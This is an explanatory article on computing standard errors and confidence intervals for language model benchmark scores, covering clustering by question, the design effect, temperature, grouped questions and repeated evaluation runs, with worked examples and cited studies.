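# Standard errors for language model benchmarks with repeated samples per question and one training run

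## What a benchmark score estimates and what makes it vary

A language model benchmark is a set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers put each question to a model, mark the output (usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one), and report the average as the model's score. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Many evaluations therefore collect several answers, called *samples*, to each question. N is the number of questions, and K is the number of samples per question.

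Repeating a benchmark measurement would give a somewhat different score, and an error bar shows how different. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats evaluations as experiments and analyses them with methods used in other sciences. The size of the error bar depends on whether repeating the measurement means sampling new answers from the same model, drawing new questions, or training a new model with the same procedure.

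### The statistical terms

The *variance* of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance and measures the same spread in the quantity's own units. The *standard error* of an estimate is the standard deviation it would have over many repetitions of the whole procedure that produced it. If a share p of N independent right-or-wrong answers is correct, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/N). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and neither model ever changes its answers. The standard error of each score is 5 points, so a 2-point gap would not be unusual between two equally able models.

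A *95% interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The 95% means that, over many repetitions, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way contain the true value. The factor 1.96 comes from the bell-shaped normal distribution, which an average over many questions follows closely. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* against relying on this approximation when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions.

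*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Two samples for the same question have correlated scores because a hard question makes both samples more likely to be wrong. A hundred samples for one question therefore carry much less information about a model's general ability than one sample for each of a hundred questions.

Many published evaluations report no uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) reviewed papers from 2024 to 2026 that compare systems with another language model as the judge, and found that 45.8% reported some uncertainty and about one in five stated whether the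 evaluation had run more than once. Anand's numbers are rough. The abstract gives 46–67% for the share reporting uncertainty, and the text and a table caption disagree on whether the group had 227 papers or 92. The two reviews also cover different kinds of paper, so together they do not show a trend.

When error bars appear, they often lack a usable label. Arawjo (2026) observes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies commonly draw error bars that extend one standard error to each side of a score. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, but viewers tend to assume it is almost certain to do so.

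### Two kinds of seed

Researchers often describe repeated measurements by the number of "seeds", which causes confusion because the word can refer to two different things. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, so the same seed gives the same sequence of random choices. The *training seed* fixes the random choices made during training, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the training data. Changing it gives a different model. The *sampling seed* fixes the random choices made when the model generates an answer, so changing it gives different answers from the same model.

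A benchmark score can change with the seed used to sample answers or the seed used to train the model. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated each of nine finished models 20 times with different sampling seeds, and they warn that "single-seed evaluations" on small benchmarks are highly unstable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times and found that changing only the training seed moved a score by 7.7 points. They had each model always take the most likely next word, which removes deliberate randomness from the answers. Averaging over more samples would therefore not reduce the gap between the three Greek models, though it would steady the scores in the evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues.

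Other papers use "seed" even more loosely. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, reports three evaluations of one unchanged model under the heading "Seed Variance". In *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with rules that admit exceptions, the seed determines the evaluation data, so changing it draws new questions. A "single-seed" result is therefore ambiguous unless the paper specifies which seed was fixed. Even a deliberate search can miss the distinction between training runs and evaluation runs. Anand discarded two early pattern-matching programs for classifying papers partly because they could not tell the two apart.

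### A score in five terms

A *training run* is one complete training of a model under a fixed recipe, meaning the same data, method and settings. Let y_rik be the mark for sample k on question i by the model from training run r. One can write it as a sum:

y_rik = μ + T_r + Q_i + I_ri + e_rik

- μ is the overall level, the average score of the recipe over all the runs it could produce and all questions of the relevant kind.
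- T_r is the shift that run r gives to all questions alike. A run that happened to turn out well has a positive T_r.
- Q_i is the difficulty of question i, measured as the distance of its average score from μ; easy questions have a positive value.
- I_ri is the particular effect of run r on question i, beyond what the run does to questions in general.
- e_rik is sampling error, the difference between the mark for this one answer and the average mark this model would get on this question over endless attempts.

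The last four terms average zero. With right-or-wrong marking, the first four terms add up to the probability that the model from run r answers question i correctly. Miller uses a shorter sum of an expected score for each question and a random remainder. This is enough for a single trained model, where μ, T_r, Q_i and I_ri merge into one expected score and cannot be separated using the data.

These terms produce three kinds of noise. *Sampling noise* is the variation in a score because the same model answers the same question differently each time, and it comes from e_rik. *Question noise* is the variation due to which questions happen to be in the benchmark, and it comes mainly from Q_i. *Training-run noise* is the variation between models trained with the same recipe, and it comes mainly from T_r, which has standard deviation σ_T. Wang calls question noise "data noise" and sampling noise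 "prediction noise", but also includes the effect of training seeds in prediction noise, while the five-term model keeps that effect separate.

The term I_ri contributes to both question noise and training-run noise. For one finished model, it is part of what makes some questions harder than others, so it adds to the variation between questions. If a new model is trained with the same recipe and tested on the same questions, I_ri takes new values, which also moves the score a little. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) reports, from eight training seeds of a model with 410 million parameters, that on some multiple-choice benchmarks the model rates the wrong options so close to the right one that a small change from the training seed flips the answer. In the Greek study, a single change of training seed cut one model's success on logic items whose correct answer was "true" from 84.7%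 to 17.3% and left the other two classes of item unchanged.

If the terms are independent of each other, and the questions too, the average score of one run over N questions with K samples each has the variance

Var(T) + [Var(Q) + Var(I)]/N + Var(e)/(NK).

Taking more samples per question reduces only the last part of the variance. Adding questions reduces every part except Var(T), which shrinks only with averaging over several training runs. The Greek logic items also show a case where the formula understates the variance, since an effect shared by a whole class of questions averages out more slowly than Var(I)/N implies.

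The model also has no terms for prompt wording or hardware, both of which Hochlehnert and colleagues found to matter, or for a judge. Anand uses a longer sum of the same type in which each judge has its own effects. The five terms suit a benchmark with an answer key and a fixed set-up.

### Three targets for an error bar

Which parts of the variance belong in the error bar depends on what the score is supposed to estimate. There are three common targets.

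| Target | What changes in a repetition | Variance of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| This model on these questions | samples | Var(e)/(NK) |
| This model on questions of this kind | questions and samples | [Var(Q) + Var(I)]/N + Var(e)/(NK) |
| This recipe on questions of this kind | training run, questions and samples | Var(T) + [Var(Q) + Var(I)]/N + Var(e)/(NK) |

*This model on these questions* is the right target when the questions matter in themselves. Wang mentions a driving test whose questions are public, and particular open problems that someone wants solved. Some error bars have this target implicitly. Arawjo quotes a label on recent results from Anthropic, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". A bootstrap redraws at random from the collected data to see how far the average moves. Sampling within problems keeps the set of problems fixed, so the error bar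 covers sampling noise but not question noise.

More often, people want to know about *this model on questions of this kind*, because they take the benchmark as evidence of an ability. Miller treats the questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions, and *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on language teaching, explicitly adopts the same idea for its 1,000 tasks. This assumption is convenient but seldom literally true. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling for even part of their questions. An interval for "questions of this kind" therefore applies to whatever larger set the actual questions resemble, which may be narrower than the ability named in the benchmark's title.

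*New Report*, with which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced a longer publication in February 2026, calls these two targets "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". Its analysis of 22 language models gives wider intervals for generalized accuracy because they account for the selection of the questions. The same answers can therefore show a significant difference between two models in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

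Most research on training methods aims to estimate *this recipe on questions of this kind*. Researchers who report that a new dataset or training step improves a model want others to get the improvement when they train their own. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe comparing recipes for weeks while assuming, without checking, that running the same recipe twice would give the same score. Checking requires at least one more training run, which is a serious obstacle for large models. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports results from single runs and calls this "common practice", because repeating full runs with new seeds is often too expensive.

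Papers disagree about error bars for benchmarks mostly because they are estimating different things. *VANTAGE-Bench* calls the choice of questions the dominant source of uncertainty. Kirouane and Petrocheilos write that papers reporting one number per configuration account for the smaller of two sources, the choice of questions. Both statements can be true, since the first is about the scores of existing models and the second is about training recipes. The size of each source has to be measured, and it varies with the benchmark and the training method. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) reproduces a checklist on which conference authors are asked to state which factors of variability their error bars capture.

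### A treated model and its control

The same example applies to all three targets. A team wants to know whether a change in training, the treatment, improves a model. It trains one model with the change and one *control*, a model trained the same way but without the change. Each recipe runs once. The team then gives both models the same 200 questions and collects 10 samples per question, for 2,000 answers from each model. Both score near 50%, with the treated model 4 points ahead.

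In the example, which Miller works through, each model's probability of answering correctly is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. These probabilities have a variance of 1/12, and single answers vary around their question's probability with an average variance of 1/6. In the five-term model, Var(Q) + Var(I) is 1/12 and Var(e) is 1/6. The two variances sum to 1/4, the variance of a fair coin toss scored 0 or 1.

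The example does not specify Var(T), and the team cannot estimate it from their data because all 2,000 answers from a model share the same T_r. The team can ask whether the treated model beats the control on these 200 questions, whether it would also do so on similar questions, and whether the treatment would again produce the better model if the team ran both training recipes again.

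## Treating the question as the unit: standard errors clustered by question

When the goal is to estimate how well a model answers questions of a given kind, the independent observations are the questions, however many answers the model gives to each. Miller argues for this view on the grounds that a score is used as evidence of a skill, which another team could have tested with other questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper for a wider audience, describes the aim as measuring the skill apart from the "luck of the draw". If someone wrote a new benchmark with the same spread of difficulty, the conclusions from the old one should still hold, and the error bar should show how much the score might change.

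Part of the luck in a benchmark score comes from the choice of questions. Counting ten answers to one question as ten observations is like counting ten blood pressure readings from one patient as ten patients. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, notes that other sciences call this mistake pseudoreplication. It also cites work in econometrics which holds that the grouping depends on how researchers drew the sample, and that visible correlation in the data is not enough to settle it.

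The weak point of clustering by question is the assumption that the questions were drawn at random, which few benchmarks meet. But anyone who uses a score to make a claim about other questions already relies on a similar assumption. Without it, we can safely draw conclusions only about the questions in the benchmark.

### Why independently generated samples are correlated

Samples from the same question are correlated because they share that question's difficulty, even though the model generates each one without seeing the others. Suppose someone picks a coin from a bag of bent coins, each with its own probability of landing heads, and tosses it ten times. The tosses are independent for a person who knows that coin's probability, but for anyone else, a head on the first toss suggests a coin that favours heads, which raises the chance of a head on the second. Similarly, a correct first answer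 suggests an easier question, which raises the chance that the second answer is correct.

For one trained model, the five-term model shortens to an expected score x_i for question i plus sampling error:

y_ik = x_i + e_ik.

Let σ_q² be the variance of x_i across questions, which equals Var(Q) + Var(I), and let σ_e² be the average variance of the sampling error e_ik. Two samples for the same question share x_i and nothing else. Their covariance, which is correlation before scaling, is therefore σ_q². A single mark has variance σ_q² + σ_e². Dividing one by the other gives the correlation between two samples for the same question:

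ρ = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²).

This number, the *intraclass correlation*, is 0 if every question is equally hard for the model and 1 if the model always gets the same mark on a given question. In the running example, σ_q² is 1/12 and σ_e² is 1/6, so ρ is 1/3.

### Three formulas for one standard error

Let ȳ be the average of all NK marks and ȳ_i the average of the K marks for question i. The variance that the error bar should reflect is

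Var(ȳ) = σ_q²/N + σ_e²/(NK).

The *naive* formula pools all the answers. It takes the sample variance s² of the NK marks and divides by their number:

SE²_naive = s²/(NK).

Since s² is close to σ_q² + σ_e², the result is close to (σ_q² + σ_e²)/(NK). The sampling term, σ_e²/(NK), is correct, but the question term is K times too small because the formula divides σ_q² by NK instead of N, the number of questions. Miller calls the pooled standard error inconsistent, meaning that it stays wrong by the same proportion however many questions the benchmark has.

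The second formula replaces the K marks for each question by their average and treats the N averages as the data:

SE²_means = [1/(N(N − 1))] Σ_i (ȳ_i − ȳ)².

Each ȳ_i has variance σ_q² + σ_e²/K, and the N averages are independent, so this formula estimates the variance above. It needs no estimate of ρ, and it also works for marks between 0 and 1.

The *clustered* formula keeps the individual marks. It adds up the products of deviations for every pair of marks that belong to the same question, including each mark paired with itself:

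SE²_clustered = [1/(NK)²] Σ_i Σ_k Σ_l (y_ik − ȳ)(y_il − ȳ).

The terms with k = l give the naive variance, apart from a negligible factor. The terms with k ≠ l measure how strongly samples for the same question are correlated. If the samples are uncorrelated, these terms roughly cancel and the formula gives approximately the naive standard error. If they are perfectly correlated, each question counts as a single observation. Miller describes the formula as a "sliding scale" between these two cases.

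The second and third formulas agree when every question has the same K. For one question, the double sum over k and l is the square of a single sum:

[Σ_k (y_ik − ȳ)]² = K²(ȳ_i − ȳ)².

The K² cancels against the K² in front, which leaves

SE²_clustered = (1/N²) Σ_i (ȳ_i − ȳ)² = [(N − 1)/N] × SE²_means.

With 200 questions, the two standard errors differ by a quarter of one per cent. If K varies between questions, perhaps because some requests failed, each standard error applies to a different score. One score is the average of all marks, which gives more weight to questions with more samples, and the other is the average of the question means, which weights all questions equally. An analyst must then decide which average to report before choosing the formula.

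### The design effect

Dividing the correct variance by the naive one shows how much pooling understates it:

[σ_q²/N + σ_e²/(NK)] / [(σ_q² + σ_e²)/(NK)] = (Kσ_q² + σ_e²)/(σ_q² + σ_e²) = 1 + (K − 1)ρ.

This ratio is the *design effect*, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys that sample people in groups. The standard error grows by a factor of its square root. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the mild example of a design effect of 1.5, which widens a 95% interval by about 22.5%.

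Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, NK/[1 + (K − 1)ρ], which is the number of answers, each to a different question, that would give the same precision. As K grows, it approaches N/ρ, so repeated samples of one question are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports intraclass correlations from 0.50 to 0.93 on one benchmark where language models rated each item ten times. Ten ratings therefore gave only as much precision as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

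To estimate ρ, an analyst compares the variation between questions with the variation within them, using two *mean squares*:

MS_between = [K/(N − 1)] Σ_i (ȳ_i − ȳ)²

MS_within = [1/(N(K − 1))] Σ_i Σ_k (y_ik − ȳ_i)²

On average MS_between equals Kσ_q² + σ_e² and MS_within equals σ_e². Their difference divided by K therefore estimates σ_q², and

ρ̂ = (MS_between − MS_within) / [MS_between + (K − 1)MS_within].

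Calculating ρ̂ requires at least two samples per question. The estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance, in which case *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets it to zero. Calculating the standard error does not require ρ̂, because SE²_means is MS_between/(NK).

In the running example, with 200 questions and 10 samples each, the expected mean squares are 1 between questions and 1/6 within them. The formula gives ρ̂ = (5/6)/(5/2) = 1/3 and a design effect of 1 + 9/3 = 4, so the 2,000 answers carry as much information as 500 independent ones. The naive standard error is √(0.25/2000), or 1.1 percentage points, and the correct one is √(1/2000), or 2.2 points. For a score of 50%, the correct 95% interval runs from 45.6 to 54.4. The naive standard error gives 47.8 to 52.2, an interval half as wide, and intervals that narrow contain the true value about 67% of the time.

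Real benchmarks can show the same factor of two with fewer samples. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, with five samples per problem, which LeetCode's own judge marked. After excluding two models with irregular settings, they found intraclass correlations between 0.59 and 0.95, with a median of 0.744. For five samples, the design effect at that median predicts an error √(1 + 4 × 0.744) = 1.99 times the naive one. Their bootstrap intervals were 2.05 times as wide as the pooled ones.

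### How many samples to take

The table shows what further samples achieve for one model in the running example, with the errors in percentage points.

| Samples per question | Answers in all | Naive error | Correct error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 300 |
| 4 | 800 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 400 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 500 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 588 |
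| no limit | no limit | 0 | 2.0 | 600 |

Going from one sample per question to ten removes most of the error that repeated sampling can remove. The next 18,000 answers, 90 more per question, lower the clustered standard error by less than 0.2 points, while the naive standard error keeps falling towards zero. If the team had asked the model 2,000 different questions once each, the standard error would have been 1.1 points. Ten answers to each of 200 questions appear to give the same standard error if they are wrongly pooled as independent. Miller's rule is to raise K until σ_e²/K is small compared with σ_q².

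Repetition is especially helpful in the running example because the questions are spread evenly over all levels of difficulty. On the LeetCode problems, Zhou and colleagues found that models passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of problems, which leaves little sampling noise to average away. Unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, compared with 42% in the running example. The models ran at a setting with fairly little randomness, so the share of sampling noise may be larger elsewhere.

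If a team can also add questions, the best K depends on prices. Let c_q be the cost of adding one question with a verified answer, and c_s the cost of generating and marking one sample. A budget B pays for N = B/(c_q + Kc_s) questions. Putting this N into the variance gives

(σ_q² + σ_e²/K)(c_q + Kc_s)/B.

After multiplying out, only Kσ_q²c_s and σ_e²c_q/K depend on K. The first rises with K and the second falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

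K* = √[(c_q/c_s)(σ_e²/σ_q²)].

In the running example σ_e²/σ_q² is 2, so ten samples per question are best if a new question costs 50 times as much as a sample. If new questions cost nothing, one sample per question is best. Zhou and colleagues, who derive the same formula, estimate σ_e²/σ_q² at about 0.28 for their benchmark. With that ratio, K* exceeds 1 once a question costs about 3.5 times as much as a sample. But K must be a whole number, and K = 2 is better than K = 1 only when a question costs more than about 7 times as much as a sample. The five samples they use would be optimal if a question cost about 88 times as much as a sample.

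Errors in the assumed prices have little effect on the width of the interval. If questions cost ten times more than assumed, the best K is about 16, but keeping K at 5 widens the interval by only 1.3%. If they cost ten times less, keeping K at 5 widens it by 9%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to take repeated samples on a benchmark like theirs is to estimate the size of the two sources of noise, for which two or three samples per question are enough.

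Miller proposes a second way to remove sampling noise, for multiple-choice questions that the model answers without written reasoning. The evaluator scores each question by the probability the model gives to the correct option. This probability is x_i itself, so σ_e² drops out and one pass is as precise as averaging infinitely many samples. The method fails when the model reasons in text first, because the probability of the final answer then depends on that reasoning.

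### Why lowering the temperature does not help

*Temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely next word, so repeated answers are nearly identical. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce sampling noise, unless the low temperature is itself the object of study.

His first example is a true-or-false benchmark with one-word answers, where the probability x_i of a correct answer at temperature 1 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so it always gets a question with x_i = 0.6 right and one with x_i = 0.4 wrong. The sampling variance of 1/6 disappears, but the variance between questions, which repeated sampling cannot reduce, rises from 1/12 to 1/4. For the 200 questions of the running example, the standard error would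 be 3.5 points at temperature 0 for any K, against 2.2 points with ten samples per question at temperature 1.

Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. In the second example, where the probabilities are uniform between 1/3 and 1, the average score rises from 67% at temperature 1 to 75% at temperature 0, because the probabilities for three quarters of the questions round up to 1. The variance between questions grows about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

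These calculations are exact only for one-word answers. In a long answer, choosing the likeliest word at every step may not produce the model's most common final answer, so the rounding is only a rough guide. Either way, an evaluator who wants to know how a model performs at the temperature people use should test it at that temperature. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) makes the same recommendation. Temperature 0 also does not guarantee identical answers. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one large model at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts, because the computation depended on how the server grouped requests.

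### Questions that come in groups

So far we have assumed that questions are independent, but many benchmarks include several questions about one passage or translations of one question into several languages. The clustered formula still works if the outer sum runs over passages and the inner sums run over all marks within a passage. Repeated samples need no further correction, because all samples for a question belong to the same passage. The cluster should be the largest unit that the benchmark's makers chose as a whole, which Anthropic calls the "unit of randomization".

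Miller computed both errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The sizes of the benchmarks come from the same paper.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Naive error | Clustered error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

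The ratio depends on both the size of the groups and the correlation within them. Solving the design effect formula for the intraclass correlation gives roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. These values are approximate because group sizes vary in the two reading benchmarks. DROP has a high correlation and about 16 questions per passage, so its 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

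Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by drawing many small benchmarks from GSM-Symbolic, a large pool of school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing details such as the numbers. Over repeated draws, one model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval had about the same width in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

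Whether a grouping needs a correction depends on what would change if someone repeated the evaluation. MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark, covers 14 subjects with about 859 questions each. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* grouped score differences between closely ranked models by subject and found a median intraclass correlation of 0.001. With groups this large, even that small correlation gives a design effect of about 1.9. But a new version of the benchmark would presumably cover the same subjects, so differences between subjects would not make the score vary.

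An experiment by Qiu on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 supports this reading. Qiu divided the problems into 35 cells by subject and difficulty and built each benchmark from 12 randomly chosen cells. Ordinary intervals covered the true score 58% of the time, and widening them to account for the design effect raised coverage to 95%. When every benchmark had the same mix of cells, ordinary intervals covered the true score 99% of the time. A high intraclass correlation therefore does not prove that a group should be treated as a cluster.

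### Bootstraps, mixed models and software

A bootstrap that resamples whole questions can replace the formula. The analyst draws N questions at random, with replacement, and keeps all K marks of each question together. The average of the drawn marks is one simulated score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the simulated scores gives a 95% confidence interval. Drawing individual answers from the pool of NK would reproduce the naive standard error. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, though it is useful for more complicated scores.

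Some analysts resample the questions and then resample the answers within each question. This counts part of the sampling noise twice, since the question averages already contain it. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the extra step widened intervals by 0.3% to 4.8%, which roughly offset the bootstrap's tendency to give slightly narrow intervals with 99 problems.

A *mixed model* can also estimate the standard error. It fits a random effect for each group and estimates σ_q² and σ_e² explicitly. Mandujano Reyes shows that it agrees with Miller's formula when every pair of marks in a group has the same covariance. Samples for one question meet this condition almost by construction, because they are interchangeable. Questions about one passage may not, since two can be nearly identical while a third is different. Miller's formula remains valid in that case, but the mixed model gives only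 a pooled approximation. Mandujano Reyes also warns that on weakly grouped right-or-wrong data, the fitting program can return zero for the group variance and so hide the clustering.

Software now automates most of this calculation. The evaluation framework Inspect has a setting called "epochs" that repeats each question, and Anthropic reports that Inspect correctly computes the standard error from question averages. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a Python library that reads a table with one row per answer. Its function `cluster_ci` resamples whole questions or whole passages. It also offers standard intervals for proportions that assume independent marks, so a user who passes all 2,000 answers to one of those gets the naive error. Miller's threefold ratio comes from DROP's passages, although Chandrahas cites it as an effect of repeated answers. For repeated answers, the factor is √[1 + (K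 − 1)ρ], which is 2 in the running example.

Resampling the evaluated questions cannot help when they come from very few groups. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that clustered errors need about 50 clusters. In Qiu's draws from ten templates, bootstrap intervals over templates contained the true score 85% of the time. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. There, bootstrap intervals over repositories contained the true score 53% of the time with tasks from two repositories and never with tasks from one, because one repository contains no information about how repositories differ.

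Qiu's remedy is to take the intraclass correlation from other data, such as published results of earlier systems on the same benchmark, and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage on the concentrated draws to between 93% and 98%. It did not work for a score that counts a question as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage reached only 76% with ten templates.

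### The objection from small benchmarks

Bowyer and colleagues object to the normal approximation behind the factor of 1.96 because many current benchmarks are small. High-quality questions in specialised fields are expensive, and some benchmarks have only 15 or 75 of them.

The intervals were tested on simulated benchmarks, where the true ability is known. The simulation drew 100 abilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each ability at each of four benchmark sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With one answer to each of 100 independent questions, a nominal 95% interval covered the true ability 92.5% of the time. Coverage was lower on smaller benchmarks. The formula also fails at the extremes of accuracy. If a model gets everything right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as happened with real results on a tool-use benchmark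 of 20 questions. Taking ten samples per question would not prevent this if every answer were still correct, since every question average would be 1.

A second simulation put the questions into groups of varying difficulty. Neither the ordinary nor the clustered interval reached its nominal coverage on small benchmarks. Of the methods tested, only a *Bayesian* one, which starts with a distribution of plausible values (the prior) and updates it with the data, reached nominal coverage at every size.

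Their model carries over directly to repeated samples if each question is a group. It has an average ability θ and a number d that sets how similar the questions are. Each x_i comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ). The number of correct answers out of K then follows a *beta-binomial* distribution. The intraclass correlation in this model is 1/(d + 1), and the running example corresponds to θ = 0.5 and d = 2. The calculation has four steps:

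1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior.
2. Weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed counts of correct answers.
3. Redraw the pairs in proportion to their weights.
4. Take the middle 95% of the redrawn values of θ as the interval.

Bowyer and colleagues provide the code, which runs in under a second.

The method still treats the question as the unit. It differs from Miller's in the shape of the interval computed after the answers are grouped correctly, which matters less than the grouping itself. Zhou and colleagues simulated 99 questions with five samples each, using the difficulty patterns of three real models. Pooled 95% intervals covered the true score 60% to 72% of the time, while clustered 95% intervals based on the normal distribution covered it 92.7% to 94.9% of the time. Pooling therefore reduced coverage by at least 23 points, and the normal approximation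 reduced it by at most about 2. However, the approximation is weakest for scores near 0 or 100%, and none of the three simulated models scored in those ranges.

The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues also favour their own method. They drew the true abilities from the prior used in the Bayesian analysis, which guarantees that the Bayesian intervals have the right average coverage. When they drew abilities from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals for independent questions became too wide on small benchmarks, which errs on the safe side. The method for grouped questions stayed close to its target coverage. But in the check with fixed abilities, d still came from the distribution that the analysis assumed, so it is less clear how well the method works when the prior is wrong about how much questions vary.

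Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation is usually adequate when its conditions hold, but they argue that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are nearly as easy to use. The clustered interval should be accurate for 200 questions and a score near 50%, as in the running example. For a few dozen questions, the beta-binomial model is the better choice.

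The normal approximation can be inaccurate when a score is near 0 or 100%, even with several hundred questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a safety test that flagged 4 of 328 prompts. The exact 95% interval for the share of flagged prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%, but the normal approximation gives about 0.03% to 2.4%, which is too low at both ends. The testers collected five responses per prompt but published only the number of flagged prompts, so readers can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the figure that matters to users.

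## Treating the questions as fixed: noise measured by repeating the evaluation

Rerunning a benchmark gives the model the same questions, so the score changes only because the model answers differently. An error bar that includes question noise is therefore too wide for predicting how far a rerun would move the score.

Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, argues that treating the questions as fixed is right when the benchmark itself is of interest, such as when reporting a result on a published benchmark or auditing a closed collection of test items. Suppose a model always solves half of 200 problems and never solves the other half. It scores exactly 50% on every run, yet the standard error clustered by question is 3.5 points. That standard error applies to predictions about other problems, while the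 standard error for a rerun on the same 200 problems is zero.

Keeping the questions fixed also avoids the assumption that they are random draws from a larger population. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) drops that assumption by estimating "finite-bank" accuracy, the score on one given list of questions. Its method uses only some of the questions, so the estimate again depends on which ones are chosen, but the evaluator controls that choice. If the evaluator draws a simple random sample of n of the N questions, the question part of the variance is about (σ_q²/n)(1 − n/N), which reaches zero when all N are used.

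### The standard error for fixed questions

Once the model and the questions are fixed, only the sampling error e_ik varies. The squared standard error is the average variance within questions divided by the number of answers:

SE²_fixed = σ_e²/(NK).

As before, MS_within estimates σ_e².

In the running example σ_e² is 1/6, so 2,000 answers give a standard error of √(1/12,000), or 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for new questions. The 95% interval runs from 48.2 to 51.8 instead of 45.6 to 54.4. More sampling can bring this error as close to zero as desired. With 100 samples per question it would be 0.3 points, while the error for new questions would still be 2.1 points.

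The naive formula, which understates the standard error for new questions, overstates it for fixed ones because it treats differences in difficulty as noise. Its result is 1/√(1 − ρ) times the correct standard error, or 1.22 times in the running example. At the median intraclass correlation of 0.744 that Zhou and colleagues found on LeetCode problems, the factor is 1.98. Ye cites their observation that the pooled interval is about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed problems. NIST likewise finds that the usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the question results by √N, gives unnecessarily wide intervals for accuracy on a fixed benchmark.

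### Twenty runs of the same benchmark

In their 20-run evaluation, Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters at a temperature of 0.8. They used three sets of mathematics problems: AIME'24 (30 problems), AMC'23 (40) and MATH500 (500). Scores varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME'24 and up to 13 on AMC'23. Because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each additional correct answer adds 3.3 points.

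The paper describes 5 to 15 points as the standard deviation across seeds, which cannot be right for AIME'24 if the model answers the questions independently. The standard deviation of a score on 30 questions is then at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and it reaches that maximum only if the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. For MATH500, the maximum is 2.2 points. The reported figures are more plausibly the gap between the highest and lowest of 20 scores. For roughly normal scores, that gap averages 3.7 standard deviations, so a gap of 15 points would correspond to a standard deviation of about 4 points, a little more than one AIME'24 question.

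These models date from early 2025 or before, and their scores are now only of historical interest. The finding that scores are unstable still applies, because the instability comes from the small number of questions and success probabilities well away from 0 and 1. The scores of a newer model that solves nearly every AIME'24 problem will vary less on that test, but just as much on a 30-question test that is hard for it.

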